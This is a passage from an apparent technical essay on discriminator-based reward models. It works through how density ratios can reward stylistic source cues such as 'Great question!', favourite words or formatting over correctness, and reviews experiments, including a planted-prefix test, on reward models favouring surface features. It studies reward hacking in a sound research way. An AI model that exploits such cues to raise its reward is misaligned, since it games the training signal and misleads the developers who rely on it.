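With the original accuracies, a wrong answer without the phrase scores +0.17 and a correct answer with the phrase scores −2.20. These scores come from the exact density ratio, so more data or a larger discriminator would not change which answer scores higher. The phrase affects the score more than three times as much as correctness does because it is better evidence of who wrote the answer.

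The ratio still contains information about correctness. If two answers both have the phrase, or both lack it, the correct one scores higher. When a random correct sample from the policy is compared with a random wrong one, the wrong one scores higher only if it lacks the phrase and the correct one has it, which happens in 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 percent, of pairs. The ratio ranks the other 76 percent correctly. Best-of-16 returns a correct answer 99 percent of the time, because sixteen samples almost always include a correct one without the phrase. Where demonstrators are better than the policy, a developer can gain a lot from a score even if it mixes quality with irrelevant habits.

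That gain shrinks as the policy becomes more accurate. If the policy were correct 75 percent of the time, correctness would be worth only 0.29 nats, and at 80 percent it would be worth nothing. In either case, omitting the phrase would still be worth 3.35 nats.

When the policy is more accurate than the demonstrator, the ratio penalises correctness. With the accuracies swapped, being correct subtracts 0.98 nats from the score, because wrong answers are now more typical of the demonstrator than of the policy. The highest score goes to a wrong answer without the phrase. The ratio ranks the correct answer higher in only 24 percent of mixed pairs, and best-of-16 lowers accuracy from 80 percent to 26 percent. Reinforcement learning could do further damage, because it changes how often the policy produces each kind of answer.

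Developers could not detect the reversal from how well the discriminator separates demonstrations from samples. The usual measure of this is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen demonstration scores higher than a randomly chosen sample, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC is 0.82 whether the accuracies are original or swapped. To tell the two cases apart, developers need independent evidence of which answers are correct.

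### Do the separating features rank the policy's samples?

A discriminator learns to distinguish demonstrations from samples, but best-of-N uses it to compare several samples from one policy. These are different tasks, as Wiliński and colleagues stress, and some features matter for only one of them.

If the policy opened every answer with the same greeting, the greeting would lower every sample's score equally and leave their order unchanged. An advantage of the demonstrator's can be just as useless for ranking. If human experts always mention a fabric's care label and the policy never does, the difference separates the two sources but doesn't help choose among the policy's samples. Conversely, when the demonstrator and the policy are both correct 70 percent of the time, correctness contributes nothing to the ratio, even though it is the most important difference among the samples.

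The ratio ranks samples well when the policy's better samples differ from its worse ones in the same way that demonstrations differ from samples. This is plausible in mathematics, where a correct sample and an expert's solution reach the same result. It is less plausible when the policy only sometimes writes in the demonstrator's style, for reasons unrelated to the content. The phrase in the example causes so much trouble because it appears in 60 percent of the policy's answers and is missing from the rest. The evidence is mixed. Choosing among samples with Cai and colleagues' critic raised accuracy in mathematics, while Wiliński and colleagues' discriminators, trained on GPT-5.1's responses, separated the sources well but improved selection only modestly.

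### Noisy labels and biased preferences

The penalty on correct answers with the phrase arises even though the labels of origin in the example are all accurate. An annotator's quality labels can be more useful even when some are wrong. Suppose an annotator compares a correct sample with a wrong one and picks the correct one only 70 percent of the time, with the mistakes unrelated to the phrase. A reward model fitted to many such choices assigns correctness a value of ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85 nats, and assigns the phrase zero. The annotator's mistakes shrink the difference in score between good and bad answers, but more labels make the estimate more precise. More labels of origin only bring the score of a correct answer with the phrase closer to −2.20.

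Reward models trained on preferences have biases too. *DynaCF* (2026) lists response length, formatting and markers of confidence among the surface features that these models can reward in place of quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the preference for length to two causes. Raters tend to give longer responses higher ratings, and a reward model that compresses many aspects of quality into one number can represent length more easily than conciseness. Because these models are trained on people's judgements of quality, more careful annotators and more varied comparisons could correct their mistakes. More careful annotation would not help a model trained on labels of origin, which record only whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

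A reward model trained on preference data and a discriminator can err in opposite directions on the same text. *One Bias After Another* (2026) studied responses from 24 language models and measured whether reward models gave higher scores to text typical of particular models. It suggests that reward models may favour the styles of model families that are common in preference data, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. A reward model with this bias would raise a response's score for sounding like Qwen, while a discriminator trained to separate a Qwen policy from human writers would lower it, regardless of how helpful the response is.

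### When human-like style is part of quality

Calling a feature a source cue assumes that it doesn't affect quality. That is roughly true of a greeting before laundry advice. But in fiction, much of what readers value is how the text is written, and habits that reveal that a machine wrote the story may also make it worse.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested this by scoring the excerpts with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. Among excerpts from prompted models and human experts, a one-unit rise in the detector's score cut the odds that an MFA-trained reader would prefer an excerpt's writing by a factor of about 7.5. General readers did not penalise detectable text. Measured stylistic features, chiefly the density of clichés, accounted for 16.4 percent of the effect among MFA-trained readers. After the models were fine-tuned, Pangram flagged only 3 percent of their excerpts,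 down from 97 percent, and the penalty largely disappeared.

For expert readers of fiction, a score for human authorship can agree with quality. But Pangram flagged nearly all the prompted AI text and none of the human text, so its score was close to a label of each excerpt as human or AI. The correlation therefore mostly reflects these readers' preference for the human writers. It provides little evidence about whether the less detectable of two AI excerpts is better, which a discriminator would have to judge in best-of-N.

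Some stylistic qualities belong to a body of work and can't be seen in a single text. Damani and colleagues trained one policy to win an AI judge's approval, and more than half its stories took on an ominous tone, compared with 10 percent of the human stories. An ominous tone isn't a flaw in a single story, so a judge that reads stories one at a time has no reason to mark it down. The density ratio, however, is lower for a tone the policy overuses. If the policy writes ominously half the time, that tone has a log ratio of ln(0.10/0.50), or −1.61, while all other tones together have +0.59. A developer who wants the variety of human fiction therefore has a good reason to use the ratio as a reward, because it favors matching the human proportions. Matching proportions is the wrong aim for correctness, because developers don't want a policy to be wrong as often as its demonstrator.

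Training with the discriminator alone kept Damani and colleagues' policy close to the human distribution but raised its win rate against human stories only slightly, so matching human style was not enough to make the stories good. Adding the AI judge's verdict raised the win rate to 22 percent and preserved much more variety than training with the verdict alone.

The argument for human style also depends on who wrote the demonstrations. If a stronger language model wrote them, the discriminator rewards that model's style. If the prompted models in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study had written the demonstrations, the reward would have favoured writing that MFA-trained readers disliked.

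Even where style matters, the ratio doesn't give it the weight that readers would. Some people find "Great question!" irritating. But in the worked example, an answer gets 3.35 nats for leaving it out whether readers hate the phrase, like it or never notice it.

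## The cues that separate model text from demonstrations

A discriminator can learn any difference between two sources of text. Some differences, such as a stock greeting, are easy to notice and delete, but most are less conspicuous. Research on detecting machine-generated text documents them best. Its classifiers do the same job as a discriminator, but nobody uses their scores to train a policy. Studies comparing human and machine text are relevant to rewards trained with human demonstrations, while studies that tell one model from another are relevant when the demonstrations come from a stronger model.

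### Formatting and length

A discriminator may be able to detect machine-written text without using the words at all. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten collections of human and machine-written scientific texts used to test detectors. They fitted a logistic regression to 27 features, such as sentence length, punctuation and spacing, that don't record which words a text contains. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.833 to 0.997. In one collection of preprint abstracts, checking for a double space distinguished human from machine-written text with 99 percent accuracy. The human abstracts had kept the spacing and line breaks of their original files, while the machine-written ones were mostly a single unbroken block.

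A developer who copies demonstrations from documents and takes samples directly from the policy could accidentally introduce the same formatting difference. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained RoBERTa, the model that served as TextGAIL's discriminator, on the preprint abstracts. It scored at least 0.995 on new abstracts from the same collection. On four collections without the formatting difference, it put every text in one class. Giving all the training texts the same formatting raised its average score on those four from 0.333 to 0.652. DeBERTa, a similar model, never learned the cue because its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) discards line breaks and repeated spaces.

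Each model also has formatting habits of its own. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of five chat models, including ChatGPT and Claude, and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a response. It was right for 97.1 percent of new responses, compared with 20 percent for guessing. When they kept only the bold type, headings, lists and similar elements and replaced all other text with a placeholder, a classifier still reached 73.1 percent. But formatting was far from the only cue. For a group of four smaller models, asking for plain text lowered accuracy only from 96.3 to 91.4 percent, and asking for one paragraph of at most 100 words lowered it to 93.0 percent.

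Length is a less reliable cue than often assumed. In Voznyuk and Grabovoy's ten collections, length alone gave an AUC between 0.49 and 0.78. Its usefulness also varies by model. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation to separate human replies from a model's, with 98.3 percent accuracy for GPT-4 and 92.5 percent for GPT-5. Length mattered much less for GPT-5, while punctuation and typing errors mattered more. Where length does separate the sources, a policy can easily change it, and Wiliński and colleagues identified a length shortcut in their own training runs.

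### Favourite words and openings

Sun and colleagues also removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words of each response. Accuracy was still 88.9 percent, so word choice is usually enough to identify the model. Accuracy was about 50 percent with only the first token. ChatGPT often began with "certainly", while Claude tended to refer back to the prompt with phrases such as "based on the text". A new classifier reached 91.4 percent accuracy even after another model had paraphrased every response, which suggests that the models also differ in what they mention.

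A developer who uses GPT-4's responses as demonstrations therefore can't assume that two language models will sound alike. Supervised fine-tuning should remove some of the difference. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the accuracy in telling them apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 percent. They didn't compare either model with ChatGPT itself, as a discriminator would.

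*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed measurements for human demonstrations. The researchers gave six models roughly the first 500 words of thousands of human texts, from academic articles to television scripts, and asked for 500 more in the same style. They compared each continuation with what the human author had written next. GPT-4o used "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate, and the word appeared in 23 percent of its continuations. With a ratio of 155, a single use is about 5 nats of evidence against human authorship, five times the weight of correctness in the earlier stock-phrase example.

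Among newer models, GPT models use curly quotation marks and omit the comma before the last item of a list, while Claude puts spaces around its dashes and ends its texts quietly, according to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026). These profiles come from the explanations that detecting models gave for their verdicts, so they may omit some cues that affected those verdicts. According to the same profiles, GPT models also point out gaps in their knowledge instead of inventing specifics, a habit that few people would want to remove. If human demonstrators did this less often than the policy, the density ratio would penalise it along with the curly quotation marks.

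### Grammar

Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. These are phrases built on an "-ing" verb, such as the second half of "Blot the stain, lifting the wine from the fibres". GPT-4o also used nominalisations, nouns such as "removal" that come from verbs or adjectives, at 2.1 times the human rate. Using 66 features of this kind, a random forest, which is a classifier that combines many decision trees, misclassified only 4.2 percent of the model texts as human and 9.8 percent of the human texts as model-written.

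Much of this style seems to come from instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Llama 3 models without it used most features at close to human rates, while the tuned versions were much further from those rates. Larger models were no closer to human writing than smaller ones. Most policies are already instruction-tuned when reward training begins, so a discriminator that compares their text with human demonstrations can use these stylistic differences from the start.

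Asking a model for a different style doesn't remove these cues. Reinhart and colleagues found them even though they had asked for the same style, tone and diction as the human passage. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models imitated human reviewers, but each model's imitations still formed a separate cluster. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that participial clauses and nominalisations remained more common in model text than in human text in nearly every type of writing it tested.

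A cue that works in one setting can fail in another. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) criticizes studies for almost never checking how a change of genre affects the features they report. When Reinhart and colleagues ran such a check on research abstracts by GPT-3.5, accuracy dropped sharply, and classifiers trained on text from the untuned Llama models did no better than guessing. A discriminator trained on stories is therefore likely to behave differently on technical answers.

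Grammatical cues can also indicate both a text's source and its quality. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that many recent models overuse constructions that linguists associate with difficult reading. A reward that penalizes those constructions would probably make answers clearer.

### Predictable wording

The sampling method can leave traces too. One common method, top-k sampling, considers only the k most probable tokens at each step. This avoids the odd words that make readers suspicious, but it also removes rare words that people sometimes use. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito and Callison-Burch, 2019) compared three sampling methods and concluded that improvements had mainly made text more convincing to human readers, while introducing statistical abnormalities that classifiers detect easily. Sun and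 colleagues found weaker traces in the one newer model they tested for them, an instruction-tuned Llama model. They sampled from it in four ways, and no two were distinguishable with more than 59.6 percent accuracy.

Model text can be unusually predictable whatever the sampling method. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, argues that detectors rely heavily on typicality, which is roughly how predictable a text is to a language model. A pretrained network already represents typicality before any detection training. Smirnov fitted a simple classifier to such a network's internal values, using about 25 labelled texts per class. On text from models that were absent from the training data, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.893, compared with 0.831 for a detector fine-tuned on about 30,000 samples. When both methods used the same data, full fine-tuning still did better on four of five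 architectures. The stronger evidence that detectors rely on typicality is that the detector's AUC on unfamiliar models fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when Smirnov chose human and machine texts with equal typicality.

Detectors can mistake careful human writing for machine text. One of Smirnov's detectors gave the median formal essay by a native English speaker a 99.5 percent probability of being machine-written. The figure was 10.5 percent for text that a model generated at high temperature, which makes word choice more erratic. Correcting the grammar of essays by non-native writers, without changing their content, raised the machine score by 0.15 to 0.21. If a developer used such a detector's "human" score as a reward, fixing a grammatical mistake would lower the reward.

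The exact density ratio need not penalize formal writing. Polished prose is probable under both a human demonstrator and the policy, so dividing one probability by the other cancels much of what they share. Smirnov makes the same point about detectors that score only predictability, which keep one of the two probabilities and drop the other. The penalty on formal writing is therefore an estimation error, unlike the penalty on a stock phrase, which is part of the ratio itself.

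A discriminator used as a reward also has an advantage over a general detector because it trains on samples from the policy it will score. On a news collection that the detector had trained on, Smirnov's AUC stayed at 0.99 after texts were matched for typicality, so the detector had learned other cues there. Those cues transferred poorly to new models. A policy that has changed a lot during training resembles a new model in this respect, so predictability may account for more of what the old discriminator can still detect.

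### How small differences add up

Each of these cues can be weak. Suppose that at every token the writer chooses between a longer and a shorter word, and that the demonstrator takes the shorter one 55 percent of the time and the policy 45 percent. Readers would not notice the difference. Each shorter word adds ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20 nats, to the log density ratio, and each longer word subtracts the same amount. Over the demonstrator's choices this averages 0.02 nats per token. A classifier that sees one token can be right 55 percent of the time. The Gaussian approximation, which treats the log ratio as following a bell curve, gives 54 percent.

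If the choices are independent, the means and variances of their log ratios add. The variance is about 0.04 per token, so after 500 tokens a demonstration's log ratio has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4.5. The log ratio of a model sample has a mean of −10 and the same standard deviation. The classifier makes a mistake only when the log ratio falls on the wrong side of zero, which is 2.2 standard deviations from either mean, so it is right about 99 percent of the time.

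This calculation assumes equal numbers of demonstrations and samples and a classifier that knows both rates exactly. It also assumes that each token is chosen independently, and this assumption matters most. A writer who has just used a long word may be more likely to use another. If each block of ten tokens repeated a single choice, 500 tokens would contain only 50 independent choices, and accuracy would drop to 76 percent.

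Evidence that helps a reward model tell model text from demonstrations can make the policy's own samples harder to rank. We can illustrate this by combining the word-choice habit with the earlier example, in which a correct answer gained 0.98 nats over a wrong one. We assume that word choice is independent of correctness and score two of the policy's samples with the exact ratio.

| Tokens | Accuracy at separating the sources by word choice | Pairs in which the correct sample outscores the wrong one |
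|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 100% |
| 50 | 76% | 69% |
| 100 | 84% | 64% |
| 200 | 92% | 60% |
| 500 | 99% | 56% |

At 500 tokens, the difference between two samples' scores has a standard deviation of 6.3 nats from word choice alone. A correct sample's advantage of 0.98 nats is small compared with that noise, so best-of-N would choose mostly based on which sample happened to contain more short words.

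### The limit on any detector

The total variation distance between two sources sets a limit on how well any classifier can separate them. This distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the sources give to the same set of responses. It is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they never produce the same response. Suppose a classifier labels every response in some set A as a demonstration. With equal numbers from each source, its accuracy is

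½ p(A) + ½ (1 − q(A)) = ½ + ½ (p(A) − q(A)),

which can't exceed (1 + TV)/2. A classifier reaches this limit by putting into A every response that is likelier under the demonstrator, so thresholding the exact density ratio at 1 is the best possible test.

The AUC also cannot exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) discuss a distance of 0.1, the same as for a single word choice in the example above, which limits the AUC to about 0.6. Other researchers had concluded from this formula that detection would become impossible as models approached human writing. Chakraborty and colleagues replied that the distance grows with the amount of text and approaches 1 unless the two sources are identical. The amount of text needed grows with the inverse square of the distance, so halving the distance requires about four times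 as much text. Dependence between passages increases the amount further.

*Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds for longer texts. If a text has 500 independent pieces, each with a distance of 0.1, the distance for the whole text is at least 0.84, so the best classifier is right at least 92 percent of the time. The Gaussian figure of 99 percent is consistent with that minimum.

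Experiments show that machine-generated text is easier to detect when the classifier sees more of it, though the size of the effect is not always the same. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-2 to continue news and encyclopedia passages and trained a simple classifier on word counts. Its AUC rose from 73 to 97 percent when it saw two texts from the same source instead of one. Under the Gaussian approximation, doubling independent evidence would raise the AUC only to about 81 percent, so part of the gain may come from how they assembled the pairs.

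Total variation counts every difference, whether or not it matters to a reader, so a detector could reach the same high accuracy from 500 trivial word choices or from one serious difference in competence.

### Why training favours easy cues

The exact ratio at least gives correctness its 0.98 nats. A trained discriminator may give it less, because neural networks tend to learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the training labels but aren't what the designer intended. A whole story contains many possible shortcuts.

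Whether a network uses a feature depends on how well the feature predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it from the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these predictivity and availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They built artificial datasets with two features, one that agreed with the label 90 percent of the time and a less reliable one that they made more available by scaling it up. When the scaling was large enough, networks relied more on the less reliable feature. Deeper networks showed a stronger bias, while linear models showed little. In a similar test with images, a network favoured whichever object covered more pixels.

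The cues that distinguish model text from demonstrations repeat, which makes them easier for a reward model to pick up. A formatting habit may appear on every line of an answer, and a favourite construction in every paragraph. An error such as advising hot water for a wine stain might appear only once, and recognising it requires knowing something about stains.

Cross-entropy training adds a second problem. The training signal from a demonstration is proportional to 1 − D, the discriminator's remaining error. Once formatting and word choice have raised D from its initial 0.5 to 0.99, the signal is fifty times weaker, and the network has to learn everything else from this weaker signal. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In its experiment, photographs of cats and dogs were modified so that light intensity revealed which animal they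 showed. The network classified new modified photographs perfectly but failed on real ones, although whiskers and body shapes had been visible in the training photographs.

A network can rely on one cue and ignore another even when the first is only slightly better. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) trained a network to separate two groups of points in a plane. The task required both coordinates at first, but a slight shift of the points made the horizontal coordinate sufficient, and the network then ignored the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting didn't change this.

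A discriminator gains little from learning correctness after it has learned other cues. With the earlier accuracies of 80 percent for the demonstrator and 60 percent for the policy, using correctness lowers the average loss by about 0.024 nats if it is the only evidence. If the discriminator already uses the 500 word choices, adding correctness lowers the loss by about 0.001 nats. Learning to check answers is also far harder than learning to count long words. This may be why the discriminator of Damani and colleagues learned edit size and not correctness.

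The experiments on shortcuts mostly used images or artificial data. A large pretrained language model starts with more knowledge and may already represent whether an answer is right, which would make correctness more available to it than to a network trained from scratch. That would fit the success of Cai and colleagues' critic in mathematics.

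## Testing whether a reward model judges source or quality

A discriminator with a high AUC may have learned either to check answers or to recognise words the policy uses often. To find out which, developers need tests that vary source and quality separately.

### Four tests

Developers can hold the source fixed by scoring several responses from one policy to the same prompt. They then compare the ranking with an independent measure of quality, such as unit tests or human judgement. Best-of-N sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of N responses, is a practical version of this test. As N grows, the chosen response improves if the score follows quality and gets worse if the score ranks the responses backwards. If the score is unrelated to quality, choosing by it is the same as choosing at random, so quality stays flat.

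Developers can also hold quality fixed and change the source, for example by comparing correct demonstrations only with correct samples. A score that depends on correctness alone has an AUC of 0.5 in this comparison.

Another option is to add a harmless marker, such as a stock phrase, to some responses and measure how much their scores change. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain in *RRM* that observing existing data may not be enough, because if a surface feature and quality always occur together in the training data, you can't tell from the data which of them determined the labels. They add that changing the prompt can reveal a reward model's bias. If the model still prefers advice to blot a stain when the prompt is changed to ask how to bake bread, it is responding to something other than how well the advice answers the question.

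The earlier stock-phrase example shows what three of these tests can detect. In that example, the policy is less accurate than the demonstrator and writes "Great question!" far more often. The table gives the results for four possible scores. The last score is the exact log density ratio when the policy is instead more accurate than the demonstrator.

| Score depends on | AUC, all demonstrations against all samples | AUC, correct answers only | Correct sample ranked above wrong sample | Change when the phrase is added |
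|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.60 | 0.50 | 100% | 0 |
| The phrase only | 0.78 | 0.78 | 50% | −3.35 |
| Exact ratio | 0.82 | 0.78 | 76% | −3.35 |
| Exact ratio, accuracies swapped | 0.82 | 0.78 | 24% | −3.35 |

The score that checks only correctness would be the best reward, although it has the lowest AUC for separating the sources. The last two rows differ only in how they rank the policy's own samples, so only that test shows that the last score favours wrong answers.

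A marker used in these tests must not affect the quality of the answer, but many of the features that developers worry about do. For example, readers may want a list or a longer answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) handles this by varying length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness one at a time and measuring how far the choices of preference-trained models diverge from people's. This method doesn't need to assume that a feature has no value.

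The measure of quality can also depend on the source. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that language models acting as judges prefer model-written summaries to human ones, especially when the two share little wording. Such a judge is unreliable for comparing human demonstrations with a policy's samples. It is more reliable when one policy wrote all the responses, though it may still favor some of that policy's habits over others.

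### Three discriminators ranking the same policy's samples

Sun and van der Schaar (2024) used best-of-N to compare three ways of choosing the training labels. They used two sets of dialogues from Anthropic, one about harmlessness, with GPT-2 as the policy, and one about helpfulness, with the more capable Gemma 2B. GPT-4 wrote all the demonstrations. Its content filter reduced the harmlessness set from 42,500 prompts to 25,600 demonstrations, while the helpfulness set kept 42,700.

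Sun and van der Schaar fine-tuned each policy on the demonstrations, then trained a discriminator on each of the contrasts introduced earlier: demonstrations against the initial model's samples, demonstrations against the SFT model's samples, and the SFT model's samples against the initial model's. The last discriminator's training data included no demonstrations. For reference, they also trained a reward model on human preferences.

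Each of the four reward models selected from the SFT model's samples. A separate, publicly available reward model then scored each selected response, and the response counted as a win if it scored higher than one the policy had generated without random sampling. Sun and van der Schaar capped responses at 48 tokens for harmlessness and 128 for helpfulness, which limited the influence of length. The table gives their results for harmlessness.

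| Responses labelled 1 | Responses labelled 0 | Score, N = 2 | Score, N = 10 | Score, N = 50 | Win rate, N = 2 | Win rate, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT samples | Initial samples | 1.90 | 2.17 | 2.33 | 59.4% | 80.5% |
| Demonstrations | Initial samples | 1.69 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 40.1% | 19.3% |
| Demonstrations | SFT samples | 1.66 | 1.42 | 1.31 | 39.9% | 16.7% |
| Preferred by annotators | Rejected by annotators | 1.86 | 2.02 | 2.06 | 56.5% | 73.5% |

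The discriminator trained to distinguish SFT samples from initial samples did best, beating the preference-trained model without using any preference labels. Both discriminators trained on demonstrations did worse as N grew. Choosing the best of 50 samples with either of them gave a lower score than the 1.79 the SFT model got without any selection.

Sun and van der Schaar attribute the failures to cues that reveal the source, such as GPT-4's verbs and response formats. The SFT model and the initial model are versions of the same network, so they differ in fewer irrelevant ways.

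This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a cue unrelated to quality would have left the results flat, and they fell. The SFT samples that looked more like GPT-4's writing must also have scored lower. One possible reason is that the demonstrations averaged 1.70, slightly below the SFT model's 1.79, so by this measure the samples were already better than the texts labelled as superior. A discriminator trained to tell demonstrations from SFT samples could then learn to penalise quality even if it ignored style, as in the last row of the earlier table. The drop might also come from the scoring model, which for harmlessness was built on a larger version of GPT-2 and may favour text from its own family.

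Another possible explanation is that the best discriminator had trained on samples from the SFT model, the same model whose samples it later ranked. The discriminator trained on demonstrations against initial samples had no text from the SFT model in its training data, so its scores were extrapolations. But the discriminator trained on demonstrations against SFT samples did worst even though its training data included the SFT model's text, so the two failures may have different causes.

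Source detection remains an inference in either case. Sun and van der Schaar didn't measure how well their discriminators separated new texts by source or identify which features the discriminators used. Adding GPT-4's typical phrases to the SFT model's samples would have tested their explanation directly.

A policy trained with DPO, using the demonstrations as chosen texts and the initial model's samples as rejected texts, did better on both tasks than one trained with DPO on human preferences. The labels therefore contained some useful information about quality, even though the discriminator trained on them was harmful when used for best-of-N.

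They also replaced the winning discriminator with the exact quantity it estimates, the log of the SFT model's probability for a response minus the log of the initial model's. At N = 50 this scored 2.38 and won 83.5 percent of comparisons, slightly better than the discriminator. Errors in the discriminator's estimate therefore can't explain its success. The exact calculation needs about twice the compute and memory because both models must process every response.

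### What the GPT-4 judgements and SPIN add

Sun and van der Schaar also asked GPT-4 to judge responses chosen by the winning discriminator. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and a response won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times. The chosen responses beat the SFT model's ordinary responses in 67.7 percent of harmlessness comparisons and lost in 17.6 percent. For helpfulness, they won 93.2 percent and lost 2.9 percent. Against responses chosen by the preference-trained model, they won 42.2 percent and lost 22.7 percent for harmlessness, but won 31.8 percent and lost 38.3 percent for helpfulness.

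GPT-4 judged policies trained on its own demonstrations, so it may have favored responses that resembled its own. This matters less in the comparison with the SFT model, which was trained on the same demonstrations. GPT-4 did not judge any responses chosen by the two discriminators trained on demonstrations. The evidence that those discriminators fail comes entirely from the public reward models.

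The last comparison was with SPIN, which repeats DPO in rounds, using the demonstrations as the chosen texts and the current policy's samples as the rejected ones. Sun and van der Schaar argue that training on such labels can't make a policy better than its demonstrator. In three rounds on harmlessness, SPIN scored 1.75, 1.75 and 1.77, slightly above the demonstrations' 1.70 but below the 1.79 of the SFT model it started from. Best-of-N with the winning discriminator scored from 2.17 to 2.33, but it generated 10 to 50 responses for each one it returned, while a SPIN policy generates one.

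### Good separation and modest selection

Wiliński and colleagues measured both separation and selection. They used GPT-5.1 to write demonstrations for adults and for children. For each audience, they trained a discriminator on 1,600 demonstrations and on samples from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On new prompts, the AUC was 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children.

They then generated sixteen responses to each of 400 new prompts per audience and compared the highest-scoring response with a random one from the other fifteen. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw each pair in both orders, and they counted a changed verdict as a tie. Excluding ties, the highest-scoring response won 54.1 percent of comparisons for adults and 62.7 percent for children. The 95 percent confidence interval for adults ran from 48.8 to 59.3 percent, so that result is compatible with random choice.

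A discriminator that relied mostly on source cues would produce this pattern, but so would a policy whose sixteen responses were nearly the same. Wiliński and colleagues inspected the responses, found limited variety, and consider this a plausible reason for the small gain. The ties give their explanation only weak support. The judge changed its verdict in 14.5 percent of adult comparisons and 21 percent of child comparisons, so it usually found a consistent difference between the two responses. Ties were also more common for the child audience, where selection worked better. Letting the judge choose the best of the same sixteen responses would show how much improvement was available. If its choices won most comparisons against randomly chosen responses, lack of variety could not explain the discriminator's small gain.

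In another check, GPT-5.1 wrote both groups of responses, one with the instructions used for the demonstrations and one with a neutral prompt. The AUC was 0.676, down from 0.875 when GPT-5.1's demonstrations, pooled across audiences, were compared with GPT-OSS-20B's samples. Much of the original separation therefore seems to have come from differences between the two models rather than from the behaviour the instructions asked for. Some of those differences may still concern quality, because GPT-5.1 may give better answers.

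### A planted prefix

Liu, Xiong and colleagues ran a marker test on preference-trained reward models. In a dataset of about 700,000 preference pairs, they added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to a random tenth of the preferred responses. The prefix then strongly predicted which response was preferred, although it added nothing to the answer.

The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on the altered pairs and used it for best-of-8 and best-of-64 selection. Before selection, they added the prefix to a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the candidates. A reward model that ignored the prefix would choose prefixed responses at the same rate. One that always favored the prefix would choose a prefixed response whenever at least one candidate had it. With the prefix on 5 percent of candidates, this would happen in 34 percent of best-of-8 selections and 96 percent of best-of-64 selections,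 so even a rare marker becomes a serious problem as N grows.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues found that the ordinary model was more susceptible to the prefix than a model trained with their remedy. The remedy adds training examples that pair a prompt with responses written for other prompts. In these examples, an on-topic response always beats an off-topic one, and two off-topic responses tie. Because off-topic responses can also carry the prefix, the prefix predicts the winner less reliably.

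The remedy also helped when the preference data contained no planted cues. In best-of-64 sampling on a standard set of instructions, it raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 40.5 to 62.8 percent, while the average length of the chosen responses fell from 2,992 to 1,770 characters. The original data apparently already contained harmful cues, including length, since about 60 percent of the preferred responses were the longer ones.

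These experiments are only an analogy for discriminators trained on demonstrations, because apart from the prefix, the labels still recorded which response was better. When the labels record origin, nobody needs to plant a marker, since the sources already differ in their openings, formatting and word choice. The same procedure would still work on such a discriminator. A developer could add one of the demonstrator's habitual phrases to some of the policy's samples and count how often best-of-N sampling selected them.

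### Reward models that favour machine text

A reward model can separate human from machine-generated text even if its labels never mention the source. In *ReMoDetect*, Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) used the scores of an OpenAssistant reward model, trained on preferences, to detect machine-generated text. On responses to creative writing prompts, GPT-4's texts scored above human ones with an AUC of 0.928. The average AUC over news, biomedical and creative texts was 0.790. They saw the same tendency in three other reward models. The separation was weaker for biomedical texts written by experts.

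Lee and colleagues explain that developers train chat models to produce text that people prefer, so the models' text gets higher predicted preference than people's own writing. The experiment doesn't hold quality fixed. The general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study also preferred some machine-written excerpts to those of trained human writers. A high reward for GPT-4's text may therefore partly reflect what annotators like, not only a bias towards its source.

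Lee and colleagues then turned the reward model into a detector by training it on human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, always labelling ChatGPT's answer as preferred. This is the same method as training on demonstrations, except that a chat model supplies the demonstrations and people supply the answers that would normally come from the policy. The average AUC for GPT-4's texts rose to 0.905. It reached 0.979 when they also kept the model's scores on old preference data close to their original values and added human texts partly rewritten by a language model, ranked between the human and ChatGPT answers. Labelling the human answers as preferred would have pushed the scores the other way, so the labels decide whether sounding like a chat model raises or lowers the reward.

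Preference training does not always make a reward model favour text from one source. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, tested the OpenAssistant model and two newer reward models on a benchmark with text from four older chat models. In tests covering different domains, generators and attempts to evade detection, the OpenAssistant model had an AUC between 0.70 and 0.73, while the newer models scored between 0.45 and 0.51, close to guessing. All three scored the same texts, so the difference must come from the reward models. An AUC near 0.5 means that a reward model doesn't favour either source overall, but it could still be bad at ranking responses from the same source.

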